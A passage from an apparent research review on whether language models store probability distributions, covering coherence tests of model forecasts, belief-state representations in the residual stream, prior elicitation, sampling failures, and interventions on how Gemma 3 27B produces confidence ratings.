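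The argument has two weak steps. First, the theorem requires that the order of the observations does not matter. Word order in a sentence does matter, and Zhu and Griffiths offer the assumption only as an approximation at the level of meaning. Second, they assume that the network's output accurately reflects θ, which presupposes that the stated probability is a readout. The formula would also hold if θ were the kind of document the network is continuing, and the number would then reflect what such documents usually contain.

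### Asking about a hidden cause in pieces

Current models are much more coherent, though not equally so. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven of them with the law of total probability. If *z* is a condition that may or may not hold, then

P(X) = P(z) × P(X | z) + P(not z) × P(X | not z),

where P(X | z) is the probability of X given *z*. In one item, the prompt describes three news sources that disagree about whether a textile plant will close, with a record of how often each was right in the past. Every source is either careful or careless, and the prompt doesn't reveal which. In separate calls, the model gives the probability that the plant will close, the probability that a certain newspaper is careful (and that it is careless), and the probability of closure if the newspaper turns out to be one or the other.

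Suppose a model gives a 0.6 probability that the newspaper is careful, and puts the chance of closure at 0.8 if the newspaper is careful and 0.3 if it isn't. These answers imply a chance of closure of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60, but the model gives 0.70 when asked for it directly. Potash measures the gap in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). On this scale, a rise from 1% to 2% is about as large as a rise from 33% to 50%. The log-odds of 0.70 are 0.85 and those of 0.60 are 0.41, so the gap, called the *residual*, is about 0.44.

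A residual can mean that a model's answers are unstable or that they consistently contradict each other. To tell these apart, Potash asked some questions in three wordings. Residuals of +0.6, 0 and −0.6 would suggest instability, whereas 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 would suggest a contradiction that persists across wordings. The "persistent" column in the table estimates the typical size of such contradictions after subtracting the rewording noise. The last column gives the rank correlation between the size of a model's residual on a question and the error of its direct answer. All seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts.

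| Model | Mean residual | Persistent (95% interval) | Rewording noise | Correlation with error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.50 | 0.49 |
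| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 0.64 | 0.40 |

For the two best models, the residual, which is the gap between the direct answer and the probability implied by the component answers, averages less than two percentage points. GLM and Gemini have the same mean residual, but GLM's residuals mostly scatter around zero as the wording changes, while Gemini's tend to stay on one side of zero. Averaging several answers would therefore remove much of GLM's residual. DeepSeek is almost exactly coherent on most items and consistently wrong on a few. Its persistent figure is higher than its mean residual because the persistent figure is a root mean square, which gives large values extra weight. The persistent figures come from only 83 cases per model, and the intervals are wide.

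The Bayesian Sampler can produce a persistent contradiction from a coherent store, so such a contradiction does not rule one out. With N = 10 and β = 1 again, suppose the underlying probabilities are 0.9 for *z*, 0.9 for X given *z*, and 0.1 for X without it. The true chance of X is 0.82, and the mean direct report is 0.77. The Sampler pulls the three component probabilities towards 0.5, giving mean reports of 0.83, 0.83 and 0.17, which combine to 0.72. The residual is +0.23 in log-odds, and repeating the questions would not remove it. If *z* had a probability of 0.1 instead, the residual would be −0.23. A coherent store with this reporting error would therefore produce contradictions in different directions on different items, with little overall lean. That is roughly what Potash found: in six of the seven models, a shared lean accounted for no more than a sixth of the squared persistent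 residual. A sharper test would check whether each item's residual has the sign that the Sampler predicts.

The correlations in the last column show that a model's less coherent answers also tend to be less accurate, so the residual is useful for flagging doubtful estimates. Part of this relation is arithmetic, since a direct answer and an implied answer that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. Models that reasoned at greater length were not more coherent. The two most coherent models wrote 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek wrote about 16,900.

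### Coherence without a store

Low residuals are as hard to interpret as high ones. Some of Potash's prompts state every probability that the answer requires, such as how often careful sources are right and how many sources are careful. On the simpler items of this kind, no model's mean residual exceeded 0.055. A model can achieve this by doing the arithmetic correctly each time, without storing anything about textile plants.

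Two mistakes show such a calculation. One prompt contains a table of 300 batteries from two production lines, some charged slowly and some fast. Potash asked for the probability that a battery would keep its capacity if someone imposed slow charging on it, whichever line it came from. The correct answer is 0.605, which adjusts for slow charging being more common on the line with better batteries. DeepSeek gave 0.6735, which is exactly 132/196, the share of slow-charged batteries in the table that kept their capacity. GLM made the same mistake about fast charging. Both models had answered every component question correctly, so they had the numbers they needed but divided the wrong ones.

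Items that describe the evidence only in words, such as "usually" or "most sources are careful", are more informative because the model has to supply the numbers. Six of the seven models still had residuals of about 0.04 to 0.11 on a verbal task about diagnosing a faulty pump. The hardest group of items used claims from HoVer, a fact-checking dataset, with invented names replacing the real ones. Each claim was true only if several smaller claims were all true, and sources of varying reliability had reported on the smaller claims. With verbal descriptions, the mean residual on this group ranged from 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

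GPT-6.1 Sol's answers agree so well across separate calls that something in its weights must turn words into numbers consistently. This could be a detailed model of how sources behave, or just a learned association between "usually" and 80%, combined with reliable arithmetic. It can't be stored probabilities for the claims themselves, because the people and companies in them don't exist.

A model can also pass a coherence test by giving extreme answers. Potash left out items with true probabilities below 0.1 or above 0.9, where nearly any set of answers looks coherent. Matta and colleagues tested confidence in answers, rather than credence about the world, using two-step questions such as where the director of a certain film was born. A model's confidence in its answer to the whole question should not exceed its confidence once it has been told who the director is. When a Qwen reasoning model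 stated its confidence in words, it broke this rule on only 4.9% of questions, but it had rated nearly everything close to certain. When the researchers instead measured confidence as the share of 16 sampled answers that agreed, the same model broke the rule on 31%.

### Forecasts of real events

Questions about real events, with little information in the prompt, come closer to testing what a model has stored. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) took forecasting questions from prediction sites and news articles, had a language model write logically related versions, and asked for each probability separately. The table gives the failure rates of o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, on five of their ten checks. A failure is an inconsistency at least as bad as giving an event 50% and its opposite 60%.

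| Check | What the answers must satisfy | Failures, prediction-site questions | Failures, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | An event and its opposite sum to 1 | 58% | 52% |
| Paraphrase | A reworded question gets the same probability | 56% | 53% |
| Consequence | If A implies B, A is no more likely than B | 27% | 18% |
| And | "A and B" lies within the limits that A and B set | 24% | 23% |
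| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 66% |

The paraphrase check requires no reasoning about probability, yet o1-mini failed it about as often as the negation check. Many of its negation failures may therefore have come from sensitivity to wording. The model could still have stored probabilities, but it would have to retrieve them differently depending on how a question is worded.

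Coherent forecasters were generally more accurate. Across the models tested, inconsistency on the conditional check correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 on prediction-site questions and 0.71 on news questions. For the negation check, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so not every check is informative. More capable models tend to be both more coherent and more accurate, which explains part of the relation. *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* (2022) also reports a positive relation in people and shows that the Bayesian Sampler can account for it. In this model, a judge who draws more samples gets closer to the underlying probability and relies less on the prior, so both kinds of error shrink.

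Making forecasts more coherent doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. For example, a forecaster who says 50% to everything passes the negation and paraphrase checks perfectly. Paleka and colleagues built a system that asked GPT-4o mini several related questions and adjusted the answers until they agreed. The adjusted forecasts did better on the check used for the adjustment, but did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy.

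The stock forecasts that Andrews and Sarkar collected from 15 newer models also show that coherence is distinct from accuracy. Each prompt listed a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked for the probability that the next one would fall in a certain range. They asked 14 such questions per stock and day, each in a separate session. Their measure, the largest guaranteed betting profit, also indicates how far the answers are from coherence. A profit of 0.002 means that shifting each answer by at most 0.2 percentage points could make the set coherent. The models ranged from 0.002 for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, a hundredfold difference, while their Brier scores all lay between 0.197 and 0.216.

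Such errors may come from miscounting data in the prompt. In one of the worst sets of answers, a model gave 0.4000 for a return between −1 and 0 (in units of the stock's usual variation), 0.3833 for a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 for a return between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but their sum is 0.7833. The three figures equal 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60, and the prompt listed 60 returns, so the model probably counted how many fell in each range and miscounted at least once. If so, the contradiction comes from misreading the prompt and is not evidence about stored beliefs.

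When Andrews and Sarkar repeated each question to GPT-OSS-120B five times, 95% of the answers were identical. So randomness in drawing tokens can't explain most of its incoherence, and neither can a Sampler that generates new cases for every answer. Asking all 14 questions in one prompt removed nearly all the incoherence, but the model could have done this by adjusting its answers to fit the others in the text, without using a distribution stored in its weights.

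The same problem affects the most impressive result for a language model. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, gave GPT-5 questions that Americans had answered before the 2020 presidential election, about Joe Biden and Donald Trump winning various states. They ran it 553 times, each time with the age, sex, education and home state of one human participant. For a single state, the two candidates' chances should sum to 1. People's sums were off by 0.248 on average, and GPT-5's by 0.00004.

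But the prompt always included GPT-5's last seven questions and answers, and each session opened with the six single-state questions. Whenever GPT-5 gave Trump's chance in Ohio after Biden's, the first answer was still in the prompt, and it could get the second by subtraction. It did less well on combinations such as Biden winning both Ohio and Missouri, which came later, when most of the single-state answers had dropped out of the prompt. It rated the combination as more likely than at least one of its parts in 18.8% of these judgements, compared with 58.5% for people. Combinations are also harder to judge, so the missing answers may not be the only reason it did worse.

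The human data in that study are a problem for the Sampler too. Any two states have four possible combinations of winners, whose probabilities should sum to 1, but people's sums were off by 1.25 on average. A Sampler that drew no samples would answer 0.5 for all four, and its sum would be off by only 1.

### Looking behind the answers

A test can also fail because of the method used to elicit the probability. *Beyond Calibration* compared two methods on one network, Qwen3.8-27B. Each text in the test had exactly one correct label out of three, for instance that the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In separate calls, the researchers asked whether a given label was right and whether it was not right. The token probabilities of "yes" to the two questions added up to 0.74 on average, and in 196 of 480 pairs the network favoured "no" both times. When the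 same network wrote its probabilities out as text, the average sum was 1.05, and it favoured "yes" to both questions far more often than "no" to both. The underlying judgements can't be both too low and too high, so at least one method distorts them. The Sampler predicts an average of exactly 1, so it can't explain the token probabilities by itself.

The same study tested Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text, and its answers only partly fit the Sampler. Answers to questions about a single label should average 1/3, and Jev's averaged 0.38. Answers to questions about "either of the other two" should average 2/3, and Jev's averaged 0.62. Both averages are too close to 0.5 by nearly the same amount, as the Sampler predicts. But when the question was whether the label was "not" the first one, which describes the same event as "either of the other two",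 the average was 0.67, with no shift towards 0.5. A coherent store with a uniform reporting bias would produce the same average for both wordings.

In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) looked for more coherent probabilities inside a language model. They gave Gemma-2-9b, a small open-weight Google model, 1,728 questions about dice and the opposite of each one, such as the chance of rolling a 5 and the chance of rolling anything else. For each question, they recorded the residual stream at the last token, after the final layer. They then trained a separate network to compress each recording into ten numbers and rebuild it from them. The training also required that reversing the sign of the first number turn the recording for a question into the recording for its opposite. They interpreted this first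 number as the log-odds of the event. The training used neither the true probabilities nor Gemma's stated ones.

On 480 new questions, the sum of the recovered probabilities for an event and its opposite differed from 1 by 0.04 on average, compared with 0.14 for Gemma's stated probabilities. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the network may lose information when it puts a probability into words. The evidence for this is limited because the method builds in much of the coherence. If the log-odds of the opposite event are obtained by reversing the sign, the two probabilities always sum to 1. When the researchers left out the sign-reversal step, the difference rose to 0.35. Dividing each pair of stated probabilities by their sum, which does not require looking inside the network, reduced the difference to 0.002.

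The recovered probabilities were also no more accurate than the stated ones. Their correlation with the true values was 0.73, so the residual stream contained information about how likely each event was. But a question about dice includes everything needed to calculate the answer, so Gemma could have computed that information while processing the question.

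## What a language model holds that could act as a store of probabilities

To answer a question about rain in Leeds, unlike one about dice, the network has to rely on what training left in its weights. A network that had learned to predict the next token perfectly would give each continuation a probability that matches how often people write it. Those probabilities form a distribution over words, but the theory of concepts requires a distribution over states of the world.

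### Text frequencies and world frequencies

Suppose a fair coin lands heads 500 times and tails 500 times, and people write about 6% of the heads but only 4% of the tails. The written record then has 30 heads and 20 tails. A perfect predictor of that record gives "heads" a probability of 60%, which is right about the text and wrong about the coin. In general, if heads has probability *p*, and people report heads at rate *a* and tails at rate *b*, the share of heads in the text is

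*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

For an uncertain event, this equals *p* only when *a* = *b*. So the two distributions match when people report every outcome accurately and at the same rate, as an automatic weather log does.

Wagner and Abend (2025) point out in *Express Your Doubts* that ordinary text rarely meets this condition. They cite evidence that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people rarely mention that a banana is yellow. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* that models also lean towards heads when predicting coin flips, even when the prompt calls the coin fair.

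Instruction training moves the token probabilities further from the probabilities of events in the world. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, always guessing heads is right 60% of the time, while guessing heads on 60% of flips is right only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. Training that rewards good answers therefore favours putting all the probability on "heads". Wagner and Abend conclude that, unless developers train a separate estimator, the sound way to get a world probability from a language model is to have the model state it.

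A network can still learn world probabilities. Text contains sentences such as "a fair coin lands heads half the time", from which a network can learn the right figure however often people mention heads. It could also learn how reporting differs from events and correct for the difference. But models have so far done poorly on population statistics. Plečko and Okanović infer from their benchmark that the models' causal knowledge must be limited too, since a full causal model of a population would imply its statistics. Their inference assumes that the models' answers reflect everything they have stored.

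### Learning from examples in the prompt

If a prompt pairs several countries with their capitals and ends with a new country, a language model will usually supply its capital. Researchers call this *in-context learning* because the model's weights don't change. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) attributes it to the coherence of training documents. A biography stays a biography to the end, so a network that predicts text well has to infer what kind of document it is continuing. On their account, it infers the concept shared by the examples in a prompt in the same way. They trained networks on a small artificial dataset with this kind of coherence, and the networks did learn from examples in prompts.

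This would give the weights something like a generative model, meaning a range of possible text-producing processes with a prior probability for each. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) derive a testable prediction from this idea in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* When data are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information, as with flips of one coin, a Bayesian reasoner's predictions have the *martingale property*. This means that updating on data generated from its own predictions doesn't change those predictions on average.

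Suppose a reasoner starts by treating every bias of a coin as equally likely, then sees 3 heads in 8 flips. Its probability of heads on the next flip is (3 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 0.40. It then invents a ninth flip using that probability and treats the result as real. If the invented flip is a head, which happens 40% of the time, its next prediction rises to 5/11, or 0.455. If it is a tail, the prediction falls to 4/11, or 0.364. The average prediction is still 0.4 × 0.455 + 0.6 × 0.364 = 0.40. A predictor that moved to 0.50 after a head and 0.40 after a tail would average 0.44, so its prediction would rise on average even though the invented flip gave it no new evidence about the coin.

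Falck and colleagues illustrate the danger with a drug company that is halfway through a trial of 100 patients and uses a language model to fill in the data for the other 50. If the model violates the property, its forecast can depend on the order in which it fills in the patients' data.

Falck and colleagues tested six models, including Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the simplest experiment, the models saw 50 flips of a coin with a bias of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 and then continued the sequence many times. Over 25 further flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian reasoner, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 flips, the models deviated more often. Most models also failed with numbers drawn from a bell curve, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed with written records of symptoms and diagnoses. They concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

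That rules out exact Bayesian inference, but an approximate version could fail the same test because, as the study notes, a small chance of slipping out of the task at each step adds up. With a 1% chance per flip, 22% of 25-flip continuations and 63% of 100-flip continuations would contain at least one slip. Even networks trained specifically for Bayesian prediction violate the property slightly in their first few steps, then stabilise, according to *Position* (2025). *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) accepts that exact equivalence fails but shows that a model's total prediction error can stay close to that of a Bayesian reasoner.

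Gupta and colleagues reached a similar view by studying how models predict coin flips. Given enough flips, models updated in a broadly Bayesian way, and most of their errors came from a poor starting expectation. Newer work applies the martingale property beyond exchangeable data. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) defines it for a model's successive answers to one question, and *Martingale Score* (2025) uses it to check whether a model's initial opinion predicts which way its reasoning will move that opinion.

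### Belief states in the residual stream

Behaviour that looks Bayesian might not involve an internal distribution, so some researchers have searched for one directly. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on text from *hidden Markov models*, which move at random between hidden states and emit a token at each move. A reader who sees only the tokens can at best assign a probability to each hidden state. This set of probabilities is called a *belief state*.

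One of their examples is a sequence that endlessly repeats a three-step cycle: a 0, a 1, then a new random digit that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The hidden state is the position in this cycle. Suppose a reader joins at an unknown point and sees a 1. It was either the fixed 1 or the random digit. The random digit is 1 only half the time, so the fixed 1 is twice as likely, and the random digit comes next with probability 2/3. The table continues the calculation.

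| Text so far | Fixed 0 is next | Fixed 1 is next | Random digit is next | Chance that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1 after "1 0" and after "0 1", but the belief states differ. The token after next is certain to be 0 after "0 1", but has only a one-in-four chance of being 0 after "1 0". A network that kept only its next-token probabilities would lose this difference.

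The main experiment used a process with three hidden states, whose belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. A linear regression on the 64 numbers of the residual stream reproduced the fractal. It still did so when the researchers fitted it to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest, but not when they shuffled which belief state went with which text.

Another process emits two random digits and then a third that depends on whether they differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between the network's representations of these states. These distances closely matched those between the true belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) but only weakly matched the differences in next-token probabilities (R² = 0.31). For this process, the researchers had to combine the residual stream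 from all layers.

These networks resemble small stored generative models, in that the weights encode how the process runs and the network computes a new belief state for each text. But the processes had only three to five hidden states and two or three kinds of token. The belief states for natural language would need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a network could hold them only in compressed form. The regressions show that the information is present but do not show how the network updates it.

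Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, used text closer to real language. Jerpelea generated 400,000 short documents with Gemma-2-2B while steering it along one of eight unrelated directions at a time. The directions were arranged in a ring, and each stayed active for about 20 tokens on average before switching to one of its two neighbours. A small transformer trained on these documents learned to track the active direction. A linear probe of its residual stream explained 49% of the variance in an ideal observer's beliefs about which direction was active. The probe identified the correct direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the ideal observer.

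As a control, Jerpelea trained another network on documents in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven. The probe on this network still explained 41% of the variance on the original documents. Most of the fit therefore comes from detecting the current direction from the words, and only a little from learning which direction tends to follow which.

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave a pretrained model, Llama-3.2-1B, lists of whole numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about a hundred numbers, the model's token probabilities for the next number closely followed the curve. As the researchers varied the mean or the spread, the residual stream moved along a smooth, curved path. When the mean suddenly jumped from 300 to 700, the model's predictions soon centred on 700, but they became more spread out and took about 300 tokens to narrow again.

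When the researchers steered the residual stream in a straight line from its position for a mean of 300 towards its position for 700, the predictions shifted but became far too spread out. Steering it along the curved path preserved their shape much better. So the network does use the representation, but the information in it came from the list in the prompt. The experiment shows that the model can hold a distribution within one conversation, but not that it stores one in its weights.

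### Recovering a prior by iteration

In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) adapted a method from human psychology to find out what a model expects before it sees any evidence. They gave GPT-4 the age of a randomly chosen man and asked how long he would live. If GPT-4 answered 78, they picked a random age between 1 and 78 and asked about a man of that age in a new prompt, with nothing else carried over. They ran 100 such chains for 12 rounds each and collected the final answers.

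A simplified case shows why these answers should follow the model's prior. Suppose a reasoner thinks that 25% of men die at 40 and the other 75% die at 80. A man who will die at 40 is always 40 or younger when someone meets him, while a man who will die at 80 is 40 or younger half the time. If the reasoner learns that a man is 40 or younger, it gives a lifespan of 40 a probability of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.375) = 0.40, and if it learns that he is older, it gives that lifespan a probability of 0.

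If every chain starts with the answer 80, half of the next men are 40 or younger, so 20% of the next answers are 40. In the following round, 60% of the men are 40 or younger (everyone with a lifespan of 40 and half of the others), so 24% of the answers are 40. The share then rises to 24.8% and continues towards 25%. If every chain starts with the answer 40 instead, the shares are 40%, 28% and 25.6%, and they also approach 25%. Once the answers match the prior, another round leaves their distribution unchanged. Statisticians call this procedure *Gibbs sampling*.

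Zhu and Griffiths tested GPT-4 on the strength of causes, the bias of a coin and six everyday quantities: men's lifespans, film takings, film running times, the lengths of poems, the reigns of pharaohs and baking times for cakes. For the everyday quantities, the most common answers matched those that earlier studies had found in people. GPT-4 did better than people on the pharaohs' reigns, which people tend to overestimate. The method also works on questions that GPT-4 tends to avoid answering directly, such as the date of a Mars colony, for which GPT-4's median answer was 2050.

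The researchers tested the recovered priors for causal strength by using them to predict GPT-4's judgements on new problems. The predictions were only slightly better than those from a uniform prior, which treats all strengths as equally likely. For causes that produce an effect, the typical error was 0.19 with the recovered prior and 0.21 with the uniform prior. For causes that prevent an effect, the recovered prior had a slightly higher error (0.27 compared with 0.26), but its predictions correlated better with the judgements.

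The method assumes that the model draws its answers at random in proportion to their probability. If the reasoner in the simplified case always gave the most likely lifespan, it would answer 80 for every man, and the chain would suggest that nobody dies at 40. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) re-examines the method in light of this problem.

The coin experiment shows how hard the results can be to interpret. GPT-4 saw ten flips and estimated the chance of heads, which the researchers then used to generate the next ten flips. The estimates drifted towards 0 or 1, which Zhu and Griffiths took as evidence of a prior favouring very biased coins. But the same drift would occur if GPT-4 just gave the fraction of heads it had seen as its estimate, because eventually all ten flips would come up the same way and the estimate would then stay at 0 or 1.

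In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) used a newer method that avoids chains. They gave small models random strings of letters and asked how many places in the alphabet a cipher had shifted them. The strings contained no evidence for any answer, so averaging the models' token probabilities (on a logarithmic scale) gave an estimate of a prior. Gemma 3 4B strongly favoured one small shift, possibly because the traditional Caesar cipher shifts letters by three. The researchers stress that the estimated prior is a summary of the model's behaviour, not an object stored inside it.

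### Stated priors and implicit ones

Statisticians have a practical reason to ask models for priors, since a good prior reduces the data they need. *LLM-Prior* (2025) had a model turn verbal descriptions of a coin into Beta distributions. For a description that ended with the speaker "quite confident", the model produced Beta(5, 5), the equivalent of five heads and five tails. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.21 to 0.79, which is very wide for a confident speaker. For a speaker who believed the coin favoured heads, the model gave Beta(18, 2). These priors come from the descriptions, so they show that the model can translate words into numbers but reveal little about what it has stored.

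*AutoElicit* (2024) comes closer to comparing stated and implicit knowledge. It prompts a language model to state priors for a simple predictive model. It also estimates the predictive model that the language model seems to use when it makes in-context predictions. The stated priors often led to lower errors than the in-context predictions, which suggests that a language model can describe knowledge that it doesn't fully use in its predictions.

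The difference is even larger when a model has to sample from a distribution. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%. It answered A in all 200 calls, and switched to B when they swapped the probabilities. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of calls. The paper measures error by *total variation*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities in two distributions. Always answering A to the 70/30 request therefore scores 0.30. Across five such tasks, the average error was 0.52 when GPT-4o sampled plainly and 0.03 when it described the distribution instead.

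The description tasks were easy because the prompt already gave the distribution. A test on opinion polls is better evidence about stored knowledge because GPT-4o had to supply the distribution itself. Jang and colleagues compared two ways of predicting the answers to 100 survey questions. When GPT-4o answered each question as 100 different imaginary people, the error was 0.46. When it estimated the distribution of answers in a single reply, the error was 0.22. That error is still large, but the reduction shows that GPT-4o held more information about public opinion than its simulated answers reflected.

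Instruction training makes the sampling problem worse, as Wagner and Abend's argument about rewards would suggest. It raised the average error from 0.19 to 0.34 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.20 to 0.54 in Qwen2.5-7B. Further training on computer code, without instructions, did not have this effect in Qwen. Other training can partly reverse the problem. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) describes a small Qwen model that gave heads a probability of 0.678 when the prompt specified 0.005. After a few hours of training that rewarded outcomes the model had produced too rarely, that probability fell to 0.041.

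A model's failure to sample from a distribution doesn't show that it lacks the distribution. But the failure is a problem for applying Icard's account of credence to a model's outputs, because a model that states 70% and always answers A has no tendency to generate A 70% of the time. Any such tendency would have to exist inside the network. *UnpredictaBench* (2026) includes a harder sampling test, in which the prompt describes a situation without naming the distribution, so the model must work out the process before it samples.

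### A stored number or a generator

Stored numbers can't account for the belief-state results, because the networks computed suitable beliefs for a huge variety of sequences and Llama's predictions matched whatever bell curve the experimenters chose. This favours a mechanism that works out a distribution from evidence. However, only the small networks trained on artificial processes clearly had to learn the process itself and store it in their weights.

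The evidence from large models is more ambiguous. GPT-4's lifespan predictions could come from a stored distribution that it updates on a man's age, or from a memorised average and a rule of thumb for older men. GPT-4o could have estimated the survey results from its knowledge of how people form opinions, or remembered published percentages from similar polls.

The probabilistic language of thought also requires parts that can be recombined, as the stochastic functions for strength and laziness can be for any set of players. The nearest evidence is in *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran five independent processes at once and merged their outputs into single tokens, so the text did not reveal that there were five. Tracking every combination of hidden states would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking each process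 separately takes 5 × 2 = 10. The trained network used about ten and represented each process in a separate part of the residual stream. Early in training, networks tended to use this arrangement even when the processes interacted and tracking them separately made predictions worse.

Recombination requires more than separate parts. All five processes appeared in every training sequence, so the network resembles the older probabilistic networks with a fixed list of variables. *Beyond Facts* (2026) had current language models read YouTube comments and estimate how common various opinions were. They were generally more accurate on single distributions than on joint or conditional ones, whereas a generator would produce all of them from the same simulated cases.

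To test recombination directly, researchers could train a network on some pairs of processes and then measure its belief states on a new pair. In a pretrained model, they could change the represented chance that a player is lazy and check whether the model's answers about every player, including newly introduced ones, shifted together. None of these studies ran either test.

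## How the network produces a confidence number

A network has to turn whatever its weights hold into a printed number. Researchers have traced this process for answer confidence, a model's stated probability that its own answer is correct. Suppose someone asks a model what a hare's nest is called, the model answers "form", and the person then asks how likely that answer is to be right. Kumaran and colleagues investigated when the network works out that probability and what information it uses.

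### Computed when asked or retrieved from a cache

Researchers have tested two accounts of how the network produces a confidence number. On the *just-in-time* account, the network evaluates its answer only when the prompt asks for a rating, by going back over the question and the answer. On the *cached retrieval* account, the network evaluates the answer as soon as it is complete, stores the result in the residual stream at that point in the text, and retrieves it when the prompt asks for a rating.

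The layout of the prompt makes it possible to tell these apart. The prompt gives the question, the answer and a line break, and only then asks for a rating, ending with "Confidence:". The two most important positions are the line break directly after the answer (the *newline*) and the final colon, where the network produces the first token of its rating.

Information moves between positions through *attention*, a step in each layer where each position takes in a weighted mixture of information from other positions. Attention in these models is *causal*, meaning a position can use only the text up to and including itself. Activity at the newline can therefore depend on the question and the answer, but not on the request for a rating, which comes later. If changing a confidence signal at the newline changes the rating, the network must have formed that signal before the request appeared.

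The main model was Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model with 62 layers. Gemma had written the answers in an earlier run, after instructions about confidence, and the new prompt introduced each one as an answer "you previously provided". The results therefore show only that Gemma evaluates an answer when it reads it back. It probably does the same while answering an ordinary question, but that is an assumption.

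### Interventions in Gemma 3 27B

Gemma answered 77.4% of the trivia questions correctly. Its confidence ratings, in ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain", had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71, so they partly distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers first tested whether they could change Gemma's confidence ratings by steering its internal activity. They took 25 answers that Gemma had rated "Almost certain" and 25 that it had rated "No chance", and subtracted the average activity on the low-rated answers from the average on the high-rated ones to get a direction. All 50 answers were correct, so this direction could not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding it at the newline raised Gemma's ratings, and subtracting it lowered them, with the largest effect in layers 21–25. Steering at the final colon also worked, but in later layers (30–35).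 Steering at the token just after the newline had no effect.

The researchers next used *patching*, which tests whether a position holds enough information to produce the rating. They replaced the answer's tokens with averages over other answers, which removed the information about what the answer was. Ratings that had been high fell to the lowest class. They then restored the original activity at a single position in a single layer. Restoring the newline at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered none (−1.4%). If a rating had dropped from 0.85 to 0.05, a recovery of 24.3% would raise it to 0.24. Restoring the final colon in later layers recovered almost everything, but this was inevitable because the network computes the rating from the activity there.

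Conversely, *noising* tests whether the network needs the activity at a given position to produce its rating. The researchers replaced the activity at the newline with its average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence answers. This only partly disrupted the ratings, with the largest effect again at layer 25. Either the network has other routes to a rating, or the neighbouring layers compensated for the loss.

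To test whether the activity at the newline reflects how good the answer is or only its content (such as "a word for a hare's nest"), the researchers swapped activity between trials. They took the newline activity from a question that Gemma had answered with low confidence and inserted it into one that it had answered with high confidence, leaving the text unchanged. This lowered the confidence rating, and the reverse swap raised it. Both effects peaked at layer 26 and were larger than those of swaps between trials with similar confidence. Because the donor question was on an unrelated topic, the inserted activity must have been closer to "this answer is doubtful" than to any fact about the answer's subject.

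Finally, the researchers blocked attention between chosen positions and counted how often the first token of the rating changed. They tested the long prompt with ten classes and a short prompt in which the rating is a digit from 0 to 9 and very little text separates the newline from the final colon.

| Blocked link | Prompt | Ratings that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Final colon to the token after the newline (control) | Short | about 10% |
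| Final colon to the question and answer | Short | about 10% |
| Final colon to the newline | Short | about 21% |
| Newline to the answer | Short | about 20% |
| Final colon to the newline | Long | no more than the control |
| All later tokens to the newline | Long | 20% |
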